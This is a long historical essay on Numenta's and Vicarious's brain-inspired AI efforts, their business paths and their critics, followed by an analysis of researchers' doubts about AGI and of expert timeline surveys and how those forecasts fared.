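
Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George wanted much more from neuroscience than Hassabis, who took a few general methods from it. They believed that the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the human brain, uses much the same procedure for sight, touch and language, and that a programmer who understood this procedure could build an intelligent machine.

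Hawkins had made his money in pocket computers. He invented the PalmPilot and co-founded Handspring, whose Treo was a forerunner of the modern smartphone. The Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins* dates his return to neuroscience, an early passion, to 2002. He explained his theory in the 2004 book *On Intelligence* and founded Numenta the next year with George and Donna Dubinsky, who had run Palm. In 2010 George left to start Vicarious with the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix. The two companies began with similar ideas, but Numenta got most of its money from insiders, while Vicarious went to some of the richest investors in Silicon Valley.

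### Predicting the next pattern

Numenta called its method hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). In a typical setup, the program turned each input, such as the load on a computer server, into a pattern across 2,048 "columns", which are small groups of simulated cells. Only about 40 columns, or 2 per cent, were active at once. Hawkins took this sparseness from the brain. It makes patterns hard to confuse, because two random patterns share on average only 40 × 40 / 2,048, or about 0.8, active columns. If noise removes half of a familiar pattern, the remaining 20 columns are still far more than two random patterns would be likely to share.

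The program also had to remember the order of events. Each column contained several cells that responded to the same input in different contexts. Suppose the program has learned the sequences A-B-C-D and X-B-C-Y. The letter C activates the same columns in both, but different cells within them. The cells active in the first sequence have connections that predict D, and those active in the second predict Y. When an unpredicted input arrives, all the cells in its columns become active, and the program adjusts its connections to predict that input next time. It learns this way from every reading, without a separate training period or labelled data.

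A failed prediction is also a warning. The program gave each input an anomaly score:

anomaly score = 1 − (active columns it had predicted / all active columns)

If HTM had predicted 30 of the 40 active columns, the anomaly score is 0.25. If it had predicted none, the score is 1. Suppose a server's load jumps at two o'clock every night because of a backup. An alarm with a fixed limit would go off every night. HTM learns to predict the jump and raises the alarm on a night when the load stays flat, perhaps because the backup has failed. Real data are noisy, so Numenta compared recent scores with the usual ones before sending an alert.

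The hierarchy in the name was still largely a plan. According to *Computing Like the Brain*, a listener's record of a Hawkins talk in Strange Loop 2012 Notes, Hawkins described hierarchies of sensors as something people might build in future, and prediction and anomaly detection as the uses already available. He wasn't sure that the classic problems of speech, language and vision were very interesting. That opinion put him at a disadvantage in 2012, because those problems had the public tests on which deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) was about to win over most of the field.

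### Grok

Numenta's first product was Grok, a service that learned from streams of business data. In December 2012 VentureBeat described trials with a few customers in advertising, video processing and energy. One energy company used Grok to forecast a building's consumption for each of the next 24 hours. Numenta had just hired a chief executive from the software company SAP to find new revenue, and planned to sell to small and medium-sized businesses that couldn't afford a data scientist. Numenta said Grok had improved results for its first customers by at least 10 per cent, a figure that means little unless the reader knows what they had used before.

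When Numenta released Grok for general sale in March 2014, the product had narrowed to anomaly detection for company computer systems. This was a sensible use of HTM, because a server produces readings all day, its normal behaviour changes, and nobody has time to label the faults. But a customer who wants to know about a failing server doesn't need a theory of the neocortex, and many simpler programs do the same job. Numenta did not build a large business around Grok. It later licensed the name and technology to another firm, which used them in its own monitoring product.

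### LeCun's objections

Vicarious had attracted more attention in October 2013, when it announced that its software could solve up to 90 per cent of CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out automated visitors. It released a video but no paper. Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* reported that Luis von Ahn, a co-inventor of the CAPTCHA, had already heard as many as 50 such claims in ten years. Nils Nilsson, who had supervised George's doctorate, thought it was probably a good advance but wanted to know more. George said that publishing papers makes researchers think a year ahead, and that Vicarious wanted to think further ahead.

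Yann LeCun of New York University, a pioneer of deep learning, called the announcement "a textbook example of AI hype of the worst kind". He objected that only spammers and security researchers cared about breaking CAPTCHAs, and that Vicarious had chosen its own test data, so no rival could beat it. He said that recognising objects in photographs was much harder, and that Google and Baidu already had working systems for it. He added that his own group had built a program 20 years earlier that could separate and read strings of characters. By his count, AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people made wild claims, often to impress investors or funding agencies, and then could not deliver. A user copied his post to the mailing list for Numenta's software, where a participant signing himself Jeff, evidently Hawkins, joined the discussion.

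George replied that the 90 per cent figure came from 10,000 CAPTCHAs downloaded from reCAPTCHA, Google's system, and he posted the set for anyone to use. He said that the letters in LeCun's old demonstration were easy because they were well separated, that Vicarious's software also recognised objects, and that results on standard tests would follow. He asked whether LeCun had objected in the same way to IBM's Watson, and said it was sometimes good to show results that ordinary people could understand.

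This answered the charge that Vicarious had invented its data. But outsiders could download only the questions, not the program, so they still couldn't check the score. LeCun advised journalists to ignore vague claims until a start-up has excellent results on a widely accepted test. That advice was sound, and the psychologist Gary Marcus quoted LeCun's warning with approval in *Hyping Artificial Intelligence, Yet Again* (2014).

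Some of Numenta's supporters also agreed with LeCun. One of them wrote on the mailing list that the community needed repeatable results on accepted problems. Jeff Hawkins answered that "time is on our side" and that they should promise little and let the work win people over. He was sure that in 20 or 50 years there would turn out to be only one way to build intelligent machines, and that it would include sparse patterns and learning from a continuous stream.

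By May 2014 LeCun was running AI research at Facebook, whose founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had just put his own money into Vicarious. In FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*, LeCun still called Vicarious "mostly hype" and said that ordinary neural networks did far better than its only demonstration. He said Hawkins had the right intuition about hierarchy and prediction over time, which everyone in deep learning shared, but thought that Hawkins and George had greatly underestimated how hard it was to make such ideas work. As far as he knew, HTM had not come close to the best results on any serious task, and he attributed Numenta's publicity to Hawkins's wealth and fame.

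Judging HTM by its error rate on photographs was a little unfair, because Numenta had designed it for data that change over time. In 2015 the company published a test for that kind of data, the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark, which rewards early warnings and penalises false alarms. HTM scored about 70 out of 100, against about 40 for a simple statistical method. But Numenta had designed the test itself, which was the practice LeCun had complained about. Neural networks went on to handle speech and text, which are also sequences, far better than HTM did, so the evidence of the decade supports LeCun's view of HTM.

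### How the cortical network read a letter

Vicarious took four years to publish the evidence for its CAPTCHA claim. *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*, by George and eleven colleagues, appeared in *Science* in October 2017. It described the program behind the claim, the recursive cortical network (RCN).

RCN is a generative model. It contains a description of how an object produces an image, and it recognises the object by working backwards from the image. The researchers built in several assumptions that they thought evolution had built into the brain. One is that an object's outline and its surface are separate. George pointed out to Live Science that a person can easily imagine a banana with the texture of a strawberry without having seen one. A program with this assumption doesn't need examples of every combination of shape and texture.

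To learn the letter A, RCN breaks a clean example into pieces of outline, such as corners and the places where lines meet. Each piece can move a little, which lets RCN recognise a crooked A, and links between neighbouring pieces make them move together so that the outline stays connected. When RCN reads a CAPTCHA, it first finds pieces of outline and lists letters that might have produced them. It then checks those letters against the image to find the set that best accounts for all the lines. If an A overlaps an N, a stroke that already belongs to the A no longer has to be part of the N. RCN therefore separates and recognises the letters in a single process.

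Vicarious' *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017) reports that one general model solved 66.6 per cent of reCAPTCHAs, 64.4 per cent of BotDetect's CAPTCHAs, 57.4 per cent of Yahoo's and 57.1 per cent of PayPal's. When the researchers tuned a model to one style, it solved up to 90 per cent. The 2013 claim therefore held up, but only for a program specialised in one kind of CAPTCHA.

Inside Science reported that people solve 87.4 per cent of reCAPTCHAs, so the general model was well short of human performance. But solving a CAPTCHA requires getting every character right, so a program that read each character correctly 95 per cent of the time would solve only about 66 per cent of eight-letter CAPTCHAs (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). The model was still accurate enough to defeat reCAPTCHA as a security measure, because specialists consider a CAPTCHA useless once a program can solve 1 per cent of them.

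RCN's accuracy was less impressive than how little training it needed. Axios' *Computers are learning to recognize letters like we do* reported that RCN needed five examples of each character, or 260 for all the capital and small letters. George said other learning systems needed millions of images. On a standard test of reading text in photographs, RCN beat the neural networks it was compared with while using about 1/300 of the data. It also kept working when the researchers spread the letters of a CAPTCHA further apart, a small change that badly hurt an ordinary neural network's performance. Brenden Lake, a researcher at New York University, told Live Science the work showed how principles from neuroscience and cognitive science could lead to more powerful learning programs.

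The paper met LeCun's demand for details that others could check, and Vicarious released a version of the code. But it didn't settle the larger argument, because the main tests involved letters and digits, and letters have the clean outlines that RCN assumes. Vicarious did not list ImageNet, the collection of varied photographs that LeCun had named as the proper test, among its data sets. George and his colleagues had shown that the right built-in assumptions can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. But by 2017 the large technology companies had millions of images and could do without those assumptions.

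### From 2031 to the factory floor

Early investors in Vicarious had reason to expect a long wait. In 2012 the company raised $15 million in a round led by Good Ventures, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's investment firm. Vicarious was a "flexible-purpose corporation", a type of California company that can put a social goal ahead of profit. Phoenix told Scientific American that the company didn't expect to demonstrate full AI before 2028. The venture firm Formation 8 led a $40 million round in March 2014. The Washington Times (2014) named Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the actor Ashton Kutcher among the investors, and reported Phoenix's promise of a computer that thinks like a person, "except it doesn't have to eat or sleep".

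Phoenix knew that this patience was unusual. He said in the World Economic Forum's *How artificial intelligence is getting even smarter* that most venture capitalists fund a start-up for 12 months at a time, while Vicarious could plan for ten years or more. In ZDNet's *The ghost in the machine*, a mid-decade interview, the date for a first full product had moved to about 2031. Anything Vicarious sold earlier would be "a side effect" that did not drive the research. Phoenix called such products "exhaust" in High (2016), *Vicarious Is The AI Company That Includes Zuckerberg, Bezos, Musk, And Thiel*, when the company had 30 people.

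The next year, commercial products clearly went from a "side effect" to the plan. Khosla Ventures led a $50 million round, and Phoenix told Axios that the money would be enough to bring a product to market and that field tests with customers were about to start (*A stealthy startup says it's building A.I. for robots*, 2017). He insisted that Vicarious had always planned commercial products, and some evidence supports him. VCPost reported that in 2014 he was already telling investors that people were doing many jobs that computers should do (*Mark Zuckerberg and Ashton Kutcher invest $40M in stealthy AI startup Vicarious*, 2014). The investors he had gained since then included ABB, which makes industrial robots.

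In March 2020 Vicarious (2020) announced that its first robot lines were running, packing dog toys and make-up, putting components on circuit boards and stacking boxes on pallets. A conventional industrial robot is priced on the assumption that it will work 16 hours a day, six days a week, for 17.5 years, which suits a car factory but not a company that changes its products every season. Vicarious installed the robots itself and charged for each part they handled. For the shipping company Pitney Bowes, its robots handled about 15 new products and 200 different combinations of items a month, and Vicarious reported that the cost per unit fell by about 35 per cent.

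This kind of business needs a lot of capital, because the supplier pays for the robots and the customer pays later. Vicarious's funding reflects this. A CB Insights list, apparently from early 2017, gives $68 million, close to the $70 million in ZDNet's interview. Axios put the total at $122 million after the round led by Khosla. The company's own figures, the nearest thing to a primary source, are more than $150 million in March 2020 and more than $250 million on a later page, *Intelligent automation shouldn’t be a dream*. The $68 million was therefore about right for its date but only about a quarter of the final total, and most of the money came after Vicarious had promised products.

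In April 2022 Alphabet bought Vicarious and split it. According to Clark (2022) in *Import AI 293*, Phoenix and most of the business went to Intrinsic, Alphabet's robot software company, while George and a smaller group of researchers joined DeepMind. The American Bazaar reports that the companies did not disclose the price. In February 2026 Intrinsic moved into Google, where it was to work closely with Google DeepMind and use its Gemini models, according to *Alphabet-owned robotics software company Intrinsic joins Google*.

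### The schedule and the science

Vicarious's robots started work about eleven years before the date it had given for a full product. It is less clear whether the robots changed the research. OpenCog's customers had paid for parts of the system that had little to do with one another, but the needs of Vicarious's customers were much closer to what its researchers already wanted to study. A robot that has to handle 15 new products a month cannot be trained on a million pictures of each. When the *Science* paper came out, George said in an interview quoted by SiliconANGLE (2017) that robots have to understand and handle objects, and that learning from fewer examples helps with this. Phoenix had also defined general intelligence partly as the control of a body. Vicarious seems to have chosen robots because of its research at least as much as it shaped its research to suit robots.

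Vicarious also continued its theoretical work. In 2017 it presented Schema Networks, a program that learned cause and effect in the Atari game Breakout. The program was meant to keep playing after someone moved the bat, without the new training that DeepMind's original Atari program would have needed. In 2020 George and his colleague Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla helped write a paper on how a brain-like model could support common sense, and The Next Web (2020) explained it to general readers.

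There is little sign that product work changed Vicarious's theory, but it changed the schedule and probably the division of labour. By 2022 the group that went to DeepMind was smaller than the group of engineers, roboticists and business staff that went to Intrinsic. Nobody can know what Vicarious would have built if it had spent the later $180 million on research alone.

Vicarious might well have missed language models even without any customers, because its theory led it away from that approach. Phoenix thought in 2015 that perception was "the gateway to higher reasoning", and that a person who hears about a man hammering a nail into a wall knows the nail is horizontal because she pictures the scene. Language models later learned to answer such questions largely from text, with enormous amounts of data, which was the opposite of what Vicarious was trying to do.

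### Numenta returns to the brain

Numenta moved in the other direction. By 2016 its marketing director was describing it to TDWI's *Upside Briefing* as a company working to reverse engineer the neocortex and apply what it learned through open-source software. Hawkins then revised the theory, proposing in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that the neocortex contains many thousands of columns, each of which builds its own models of whole objects.

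Suppose someone reaches into a dark cupboard and touches a mug with two fingers. One finger feels a handle, which could belong to a mug or a jug, and the other feels a wide rim, which could belong to a mug or a bowl. When the columns combine the possibilities from both fingers, only the mug fits. If more than one object still fit, the person could move a finger and feel another part. Movement is essential to the theory because a column learns an object as a set of features at particular places.

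Monty, the software based on this theory, has sensor modules, which report features and their positions, and learning modules, which collect evidence for possible objects. All the modules exchange messages in a common format. *The Legend of Monty* (2025), from the Thousand Brains Project, traces the work from 2021 through real-world tests, models of objects made of other objects, and experiments with robots and ultrasound. Numenta released the code in November 2024 under a licence that allows commercial use. In January 2025 it made the project an independent nonprofit with seven full-time employees under Viviane Clay, and promised not to enforce its related patents. Hawkins joined the board and became research adviser.

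The parent company kept the commercial work, which by then consisted of making deep learning cheaper, although Numenta had set out to replace conventional neural networks. Its main product, NuPIC, runs large language models on ordinary processors. Numenta had previously used the same name for its open-source HTM code.

In *2026 and Beyond* (2025), the nonprofit Thousand Brains Project set out to expand its community, build a platform and add capabilities to Monty in 2026. None of these goals requires a paying customer. The project still aims for machines that learn continuously from little data and use little power, much as Hawkins did in 2012. Monty recognises objects by sensing and moving, but general-purpose models can do far more in 2026, including controlling robots.

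### What Hawkins's money could buy

Hawkins's own share of Numenta's funding is hard to establish. CB Insights gives a total of $23.6 million, but no public filing confirms it. Xconomy's *Numenta Secures $5,000,000 New Round* (2011) records one regulatory filing, for $5 million, and does not name the investors. VentureBeat called the company "internally-funded" in 2012. CB Insights lists two investors, including Ed Colligan, who had co-founded Handspring with Hawkins and Dubinsky. This suggests that founders and friends provided most of the money, although their shares are unknown and they may have put in more than the lists show.

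Numenta still needed products despite its founders' money. In 2012 it hired a chief executive to find revenue and was looking for outside capital, while Vicarious was telling its investors to wait until 2028. For several years Vicarious, funded by outside investors, had more freedom to do pure research than Numenta.

When Grok did not grow into a large business, Numenta could license it to someone else and go back to studying the neocortex, because no venture fund needed a sale within ten years. Vicarious had taken more than $250 million and had far less freedom to do the same. Hawkins's independence also kept Numenta small. If the $23.6 million figure is roughly right, the company raised about $2 million a year over its first twelve years, and in 2025 it had about 20 employees. Hawkins could also go on for two decades without persuading anyone like LeCun, which kept his theory alive but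 removed one of the pressures that might have led him to see sooner where it was failing.

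## Why many AI researchers doubted that AGI was near, and how their forecasts fared

LeCun complained about Numenta and Vicarious, but he and other prominent researchers also had wider doubts about AGI. Their arguments often mixed three claims: that AGI was many decades away, that the methods of the day would not lead to it, and that "general intelligence" does not describe anything real, even in people. A researcher could hold one of these views without the others. LeCun, for example, spent his career on deep learning and expected machines to match people eventually, but he thought the word "general" was a mistake.

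A donor might still pay for long-term research after hearing that AGI was far off, but hearing that the whole approach was wrong gave them a reason to fund somebody else.

### The complexity brake

Ray Kurzweil had forecast a "singularity" by 2045, a point at which machines surpass all human capabilities. In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves answered him in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They based their case on software, because a fast computer is useful only if someone knows what to run on it. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, lists three possible routes in its summary of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

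Allen and Greaves's main reason for doubt was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists look deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each new layer is harder to understand than the last. Computer chips had improved steadily, but Allen and Greaves saw no such pattern in brain science or AI, where breakthroughs come at irregular times. They didn't think copying a brain would avoid the problem, because even a good scan would not show how the parts behave, just as a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy doesn't explain how the bird flies.

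Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the design of the brain has to fit into the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes after compression. That is smaller than many ordinary programs, but a short design can still take a very long time to find, just as a ten-character password can take a very long time to guess. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, made the better objection that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. AI Impacts added that Allen and Greaves gave no measure of how fast either field was moving or how far it had to go, so readers could not check the conclusion.

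Cannon was right that a deep understanding of cognition would prove unnecessary, although he expected brain scans to be the reason. Allen and Greaves had written that nobody could create the software without "a scientifically deep understanding of cognition". The companies that built large language models had no such understanding; they trained networks on text and found out afterwards what the networks could do. Allen and Greaves focused mostly on the brain and quickly dismissed the third route, which was the one that produced results.

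### Brooks on bad predictions

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory who helped create the Roomba vacuum cleaner, complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. His essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) listed errors in such predictions but gave no date for AGI.

One error was to mistake a program's performance on a task for broader competence. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park, listeners can assume she also knows what shape a frisbee is, roughly how far it flies and whether it is edible. In 2017 a program could label the photograph correctly without any of this knowledge. People who judged the program as they would judge a person therefore badly overestimated its abilities.

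Another mistake, according to Brooks, was to assume that exponential growth will continue. The largest iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 in 2007. If its memory had kept doubling every year, a music player would have held about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year held 256. The growth stopped because customers had no use for more, even though the technology could have gone further. Brooks thought that people who had watched deep learning improve for five years were making the same assumption about its future progress.

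He also thought nearly everyone underestimated how long it takes to put a working invention into general use. Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* quotes his remark that many researchers and pundits "imagine that the world is already digital". Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) reprinted a passage in which he questioned a forecast that robots would soon do almost all of one kind of manual work. He pointed out that no robots were doing those jobs yet and that there had been no realistic demonstrations.

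A month after Brooks's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that even the people closest to an invention may not see it coming, so a lack of impressive demonstrations is weak evidence that AGI is decades away. He cited Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, then flew with his brother two years later. Both men could be right. Brooks's questions work well for farm machinery or robot gardeners, which somebody has to manufacture, sell and repair, but less well for software that people can use on a phone they already own. By 2026, more than a billion people were using AI.

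The frisbee example has dated quickly, because current models can label the photograph and answer all the follow-up questions. The error Brooks described is still possible, but a critic now needs much harder questions to expose it.

### Marcus on generalisation

Gary Marcus doubted the method, having argued since the 1990s that neural networks generalise well only to cases that resemble their training examples. In one of his experiments, he trained a network to copy binary numbers but used only even ones, which end in 0. A person who sees 0110 copied as 0110 and 1010 copied as 1010 will copy 0111 correctly. The network tended to output 0110, because it had learned each digit separately instead of a general rule for copying, and the last digit in its training examples was always 0.

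Marcus extended this argument to the large networks of the day in his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*. He argued that they needed enormous amounts of data, transferred poorly to new situations and had no good way to represent abstract rules. He wanted to keep them, but thought researchers would have to combine them with systems that manipulate symbols to reach AGI. OpenCog's developers had been trying to build such a combination for years, with the results already described.

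Supporters of deep learning replied that the copying network was tiny, that better designs could build in the missing regularities, and that with enough varied data few new cases would lie far outside the training set. Marcus had good evidence at the time, because DeepMind's Atari program failed when the bat was raised slightly. The claim about data was unproven in 2018, but it held up later, when language models trained on a large share of the world's text handled requests that were not in their training data.

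In March 2022 Marcus published an article titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". ChatGPT came out eight months later, and the systems that have since solved famous open problems in mathematics are built on deep learning. Marcus can fairly point out that many of these systems write programs and use proof checkers, which are symbolic tools. But the neural network controls when and how it uses them, which is closer to what his opponents expected than to the designs he recommended.

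### Ng on priorities

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said in 2015 that he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that attention is limited, that automation was already threatening people's jobs, and that nobody could do productive work on the dangers of a machine whose design nobody knew.

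Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, gave a different reason not to worry, which was that a very capable program need not have plans of its own. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) reports that he thought the popular fear "equates intelligence with autonomy".

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered Ng's comparison by saying that the situation was more like a project to move the whole human race to Mars without asking what people would breathe there. This was a fair answer, because large companies were by then deliberately funding work on human-level AI. Ng's argument also depended on when AGI would arrive, and he had not defended a date. He was plainly right if AGI was two centuries away, but work on its risks could reasonably begin if it might be thirty years away. Many researchers seem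 to have agreed with Russell. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) found that 48 per cent of the machine learning researchers surveyed wanted society to give research on AI risks more priority, while 12 per cent wanted less.

### LeCun on the word "general"

LeCun objected to calling a machine that matches human intelligence "artificial general intelligence", because human intelligence is specialised. He argued that it seems general to people because they can't conceive of most of the problems they can't solve.

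He supported this with arithmetic in a 2019 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. A device with three on/off inputs and a yes-or-no output has 8 possible input patterns and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for answering them. With n inputs, the number of rules is 2 to the power 2ⁿ, so ten inputs allow about 10³⁰⁸ rules. The nerve from each eye has about a million fibres, and a brain with a limited number of connections can learn only a vanishingly small share of the rules that a million inputs allow. Likewise, if a gadget scrambled the fibres in a fixed pattern, all the information would still arrive, but the brain could hardly use it, because it relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

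The arithmetic is correct, but almost all of the rules counted are random tables with no pattern, which nobody would ever need. Legg and Hutter had dealt with this in 2007 by giving simple environments more weight, and Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2012 that a general system need not solve every problem. Hassabis made the same reply in December 2025, saying that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary.

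That seems right, and it means the objection gave funders little reason to withhold their money. If a machine can do what people do for pay, its owner will profit whatever the machine is called. But LeCun's view helps explain why current systems have uneven abilities. A mind with one general level of ability would not prove research theorems long before it could tidy an unfamiliar kitchen. People find the kitchen easier because evolution specialised them for that kind of task.

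### What researchers said when someone asked them

The critics were a few prominent people, and timeline surveys better show what others thought. The older surveys support Goertzel's complaint that a donor who consulted an expert would hear a discouraging date. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the previously unpublished results of a vote at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI. Of 123 people, 50 thought it would take more than fifty years for machines to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 50 said it would never happen.

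They also reprinted a poll that the AI researcher Donald Michie took among 67 British and American computer scientists in about 1972. Their table gives the results as percentages, but these add up to only 62, so the figures are probably numbers of people. If so, 17 expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within twenty years, 19 in fifty, and 25 later than that. The 17 were wrong. Fifty years from the poll was about 2022, when ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT did not have adult human intelligence, but it came closer than most people would have guessed in 1990.

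Researchers began polling more often after 2009. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) describes a paper questionnaire that Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel gave to people at the second AGI conference. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* covers a shorter one that Ben Goertzel and the writer James Barrat sent out after the fourth conference. Müller and Bostrom ran a poll in 2012 and 2013. In 2016 Etzioni polled Fellows of the AAAI, the main American AI association, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton and Brooks. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results. That same year, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015.

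| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What they put a date on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 conference attendees | Unknown | A machine that passes a Turing test | Even chance by 2040 |
| AGI-11, 2011 | 60 conference attendees | Under 30% | AGI, "however I define it" | Nearly half said before 2030 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people from four groups | 31% | A machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human | Even chance by 2040 |
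| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI Fellows | 41% | Superintelligence | None said within 10 years, 7.5% said 10–25 years, 67.5% said longer, 25% said never |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 machine learning researchers | 21% | Unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Even chance by 2061 |

(In a Turing test, a machine tries to pass as a human in conversation.)

The forecast dates moved later between 2009 and 2016, but this may partly reflect a change in the questions, which came to describe a more capable machine. A machine could do most professions as well as a typical worker and still be far from doing every task better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues pointed out that their stricter definition should produce later dates.

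Müller and Bostrom's poll is the most useful for comparing the AGI community with others, because all four groups answered the same question. The median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040 among participants at two AGI-related conferences, 2048 among those at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 among both members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited AI authors. The AGI community's median was therefore only ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors. The two groups probably disagreed more about whether anyone could do useful work on AGI yet.

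These figures have limitations. The response rate was 65 per cent in the AGI group, 29 per cent among the most-cited authors and 10 per cent in Greece, and researchers who thought the question silly were less likely to answer it. The AGI group also supplied 72 of the 170 responses, which skews the combined figure of 2040 towards its view. The averages also excluded everyone who answered "never". This removed 28 people, or one in six, from the question about when the machine would be 90 per cent likely to exist, so the published median of 2075 is earlier than it would have been with them included.

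Etzioni presented his poll as a refutation of Bostrom, but it doesn't refute the earlier surveys Bostrom had used in his book *Superintelligence*. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave an even chance of human-level machines by 2050, and then an even chance of superintelligence within another thirty years. Anyone with those views would have ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form. Russell, who had ticked that box himself, replied with Allan Dafoe in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Etzioni had not addressed Bostrom's argument about the danger, which did not depend on a survey.

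Nobody had shown that AI researchers could predict when AI would arrive. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined a large collection of past predictions and could not distinguish those of experts from those of non-experts, or from those that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away.

### Tasks and jobs

Grace and colleagues' survey contains the best evidence that respondents did not have settled dates in mind. Most answered the question in the table, about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A smaller group estimated when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, meaning that someone could build machines to do each job better and more cheaply than people.

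| Question | 10% chance | Even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 9 years (2025) | 45 years (2061) |
| Every occupation | 20 years (2036) | 122 years (2138) |

A job such as a surgeon's is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. The date when machines can do every job should therefore be no later than the date when they can do every task, but the researchers who answered put it 77 years later.

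Perhaps "task" makes people think of something small and well defined, like a benchmark problem, while "occupation" makes them picture a whole working life with patients, colleagues and emergencies. Respondents also estimated when particular jobs would be automated. They gave truck driving an even chance of being automated within 10 to 13 years, depending on where they had studied, and AI research an even chance within 80 to 124 years. People who had just thought about how hard their own work would be to automate may have had trouble imagining the automation of all work.

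Respondents also gave different forecasts when asked for a year for a given probability than when asked for a probability for a given year, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74.

The gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for jobs persisted. In a 2023 survey of several thousand researchers, the even-chance dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A funder relying only on the task forecast would have planned for a date 69 years earlier than one relying only on the occupation forecast.

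### A hundred billion dollars a year

Respondents to the AGI-09 questionnaire also estimated how much sooner the milestones would arrive if AGI research got $100 billion a year. Their forecasts moved by only a few years.

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), an article for *h+ Magazine*, gives the respondents' reasons. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. Several expected large amounts of money to slow progress, because scholars would turn to fundraising and administration. Others preferred modest sums for many groups, citing Japan's Fifth Generation project, a well-funded national programme of the 1980s that followed a single approach and failed. Goertzel and colleagues thought these views were sincere, since the respondents would have been the first to benefit from the money.

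According to AI Impacts, however, a typing error meant that the form sometimes gave the sum as $1 billion instead of $100 billion. Some of the 21 respondents may therefore have answered about the smaller sum, and in so small a sample a few such answers matter. The error weakens the finding but doesn't invalidate it, because $1 billion a year was still 200 times what Goertzel would ask for in his own plan that October. In written comments, respondents also objected to massive funding in general, whatever the amount.

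The result is awkward for Goertzel, who said OpenCog lacked only money while his colleagues said money was not the main obstacle. The two views are just about compatible, since $5 million a year was the sort of modest grant his colleagues recommended.

The respondents seem to have imagined the money being spent on salaries for more researchers. Very few people in 2009 thought of spending it on computing power to train one kind of model on more and more text. A few years later, Müller and Bostrom's respondents similarly underrated the approaches that went on to succeed. Asked which approaches might contribute most, 48 per cent chose cognitive science and 42 per cent chose integrated cognitive architectures, ahead of neural networks at 40 per cent, faster hardware at 37 and large datasets at 36. A combination of the last three is roughly what worked, and all three were expensive. The AGI-09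 group was probably right that $100 billion would have done little for the designs at its own conference, but its answer has failed as a general forecast about money and AI.

### What has already happened

AI can already do many of the intellectual tasks that researchers made forecasts about. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave even odds that AI would write a good high-school essay by 2026 and translate as well as a fluent amateur by 2024. Both happened on time or early. They expected AI to routinely prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals around 2060, which was more than thirty years too late. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992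 to 2025.

The AGI-09 group was also too cautious about its milestones, although AI Impacts had warned that people at such a conference were likely to be unusually optimistic. The group gave AI an even chance of passing a third-grade exam by 2030 and the Turing test by 2040. Language models could pass a third-grade exam several years before 2030. In 2025, people who chatted for five minutes with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. Baum and his colleagues had preferred an hour-long conversation, which is a harder test, so a strict judge could still say that the Turing test milestone had not been met.

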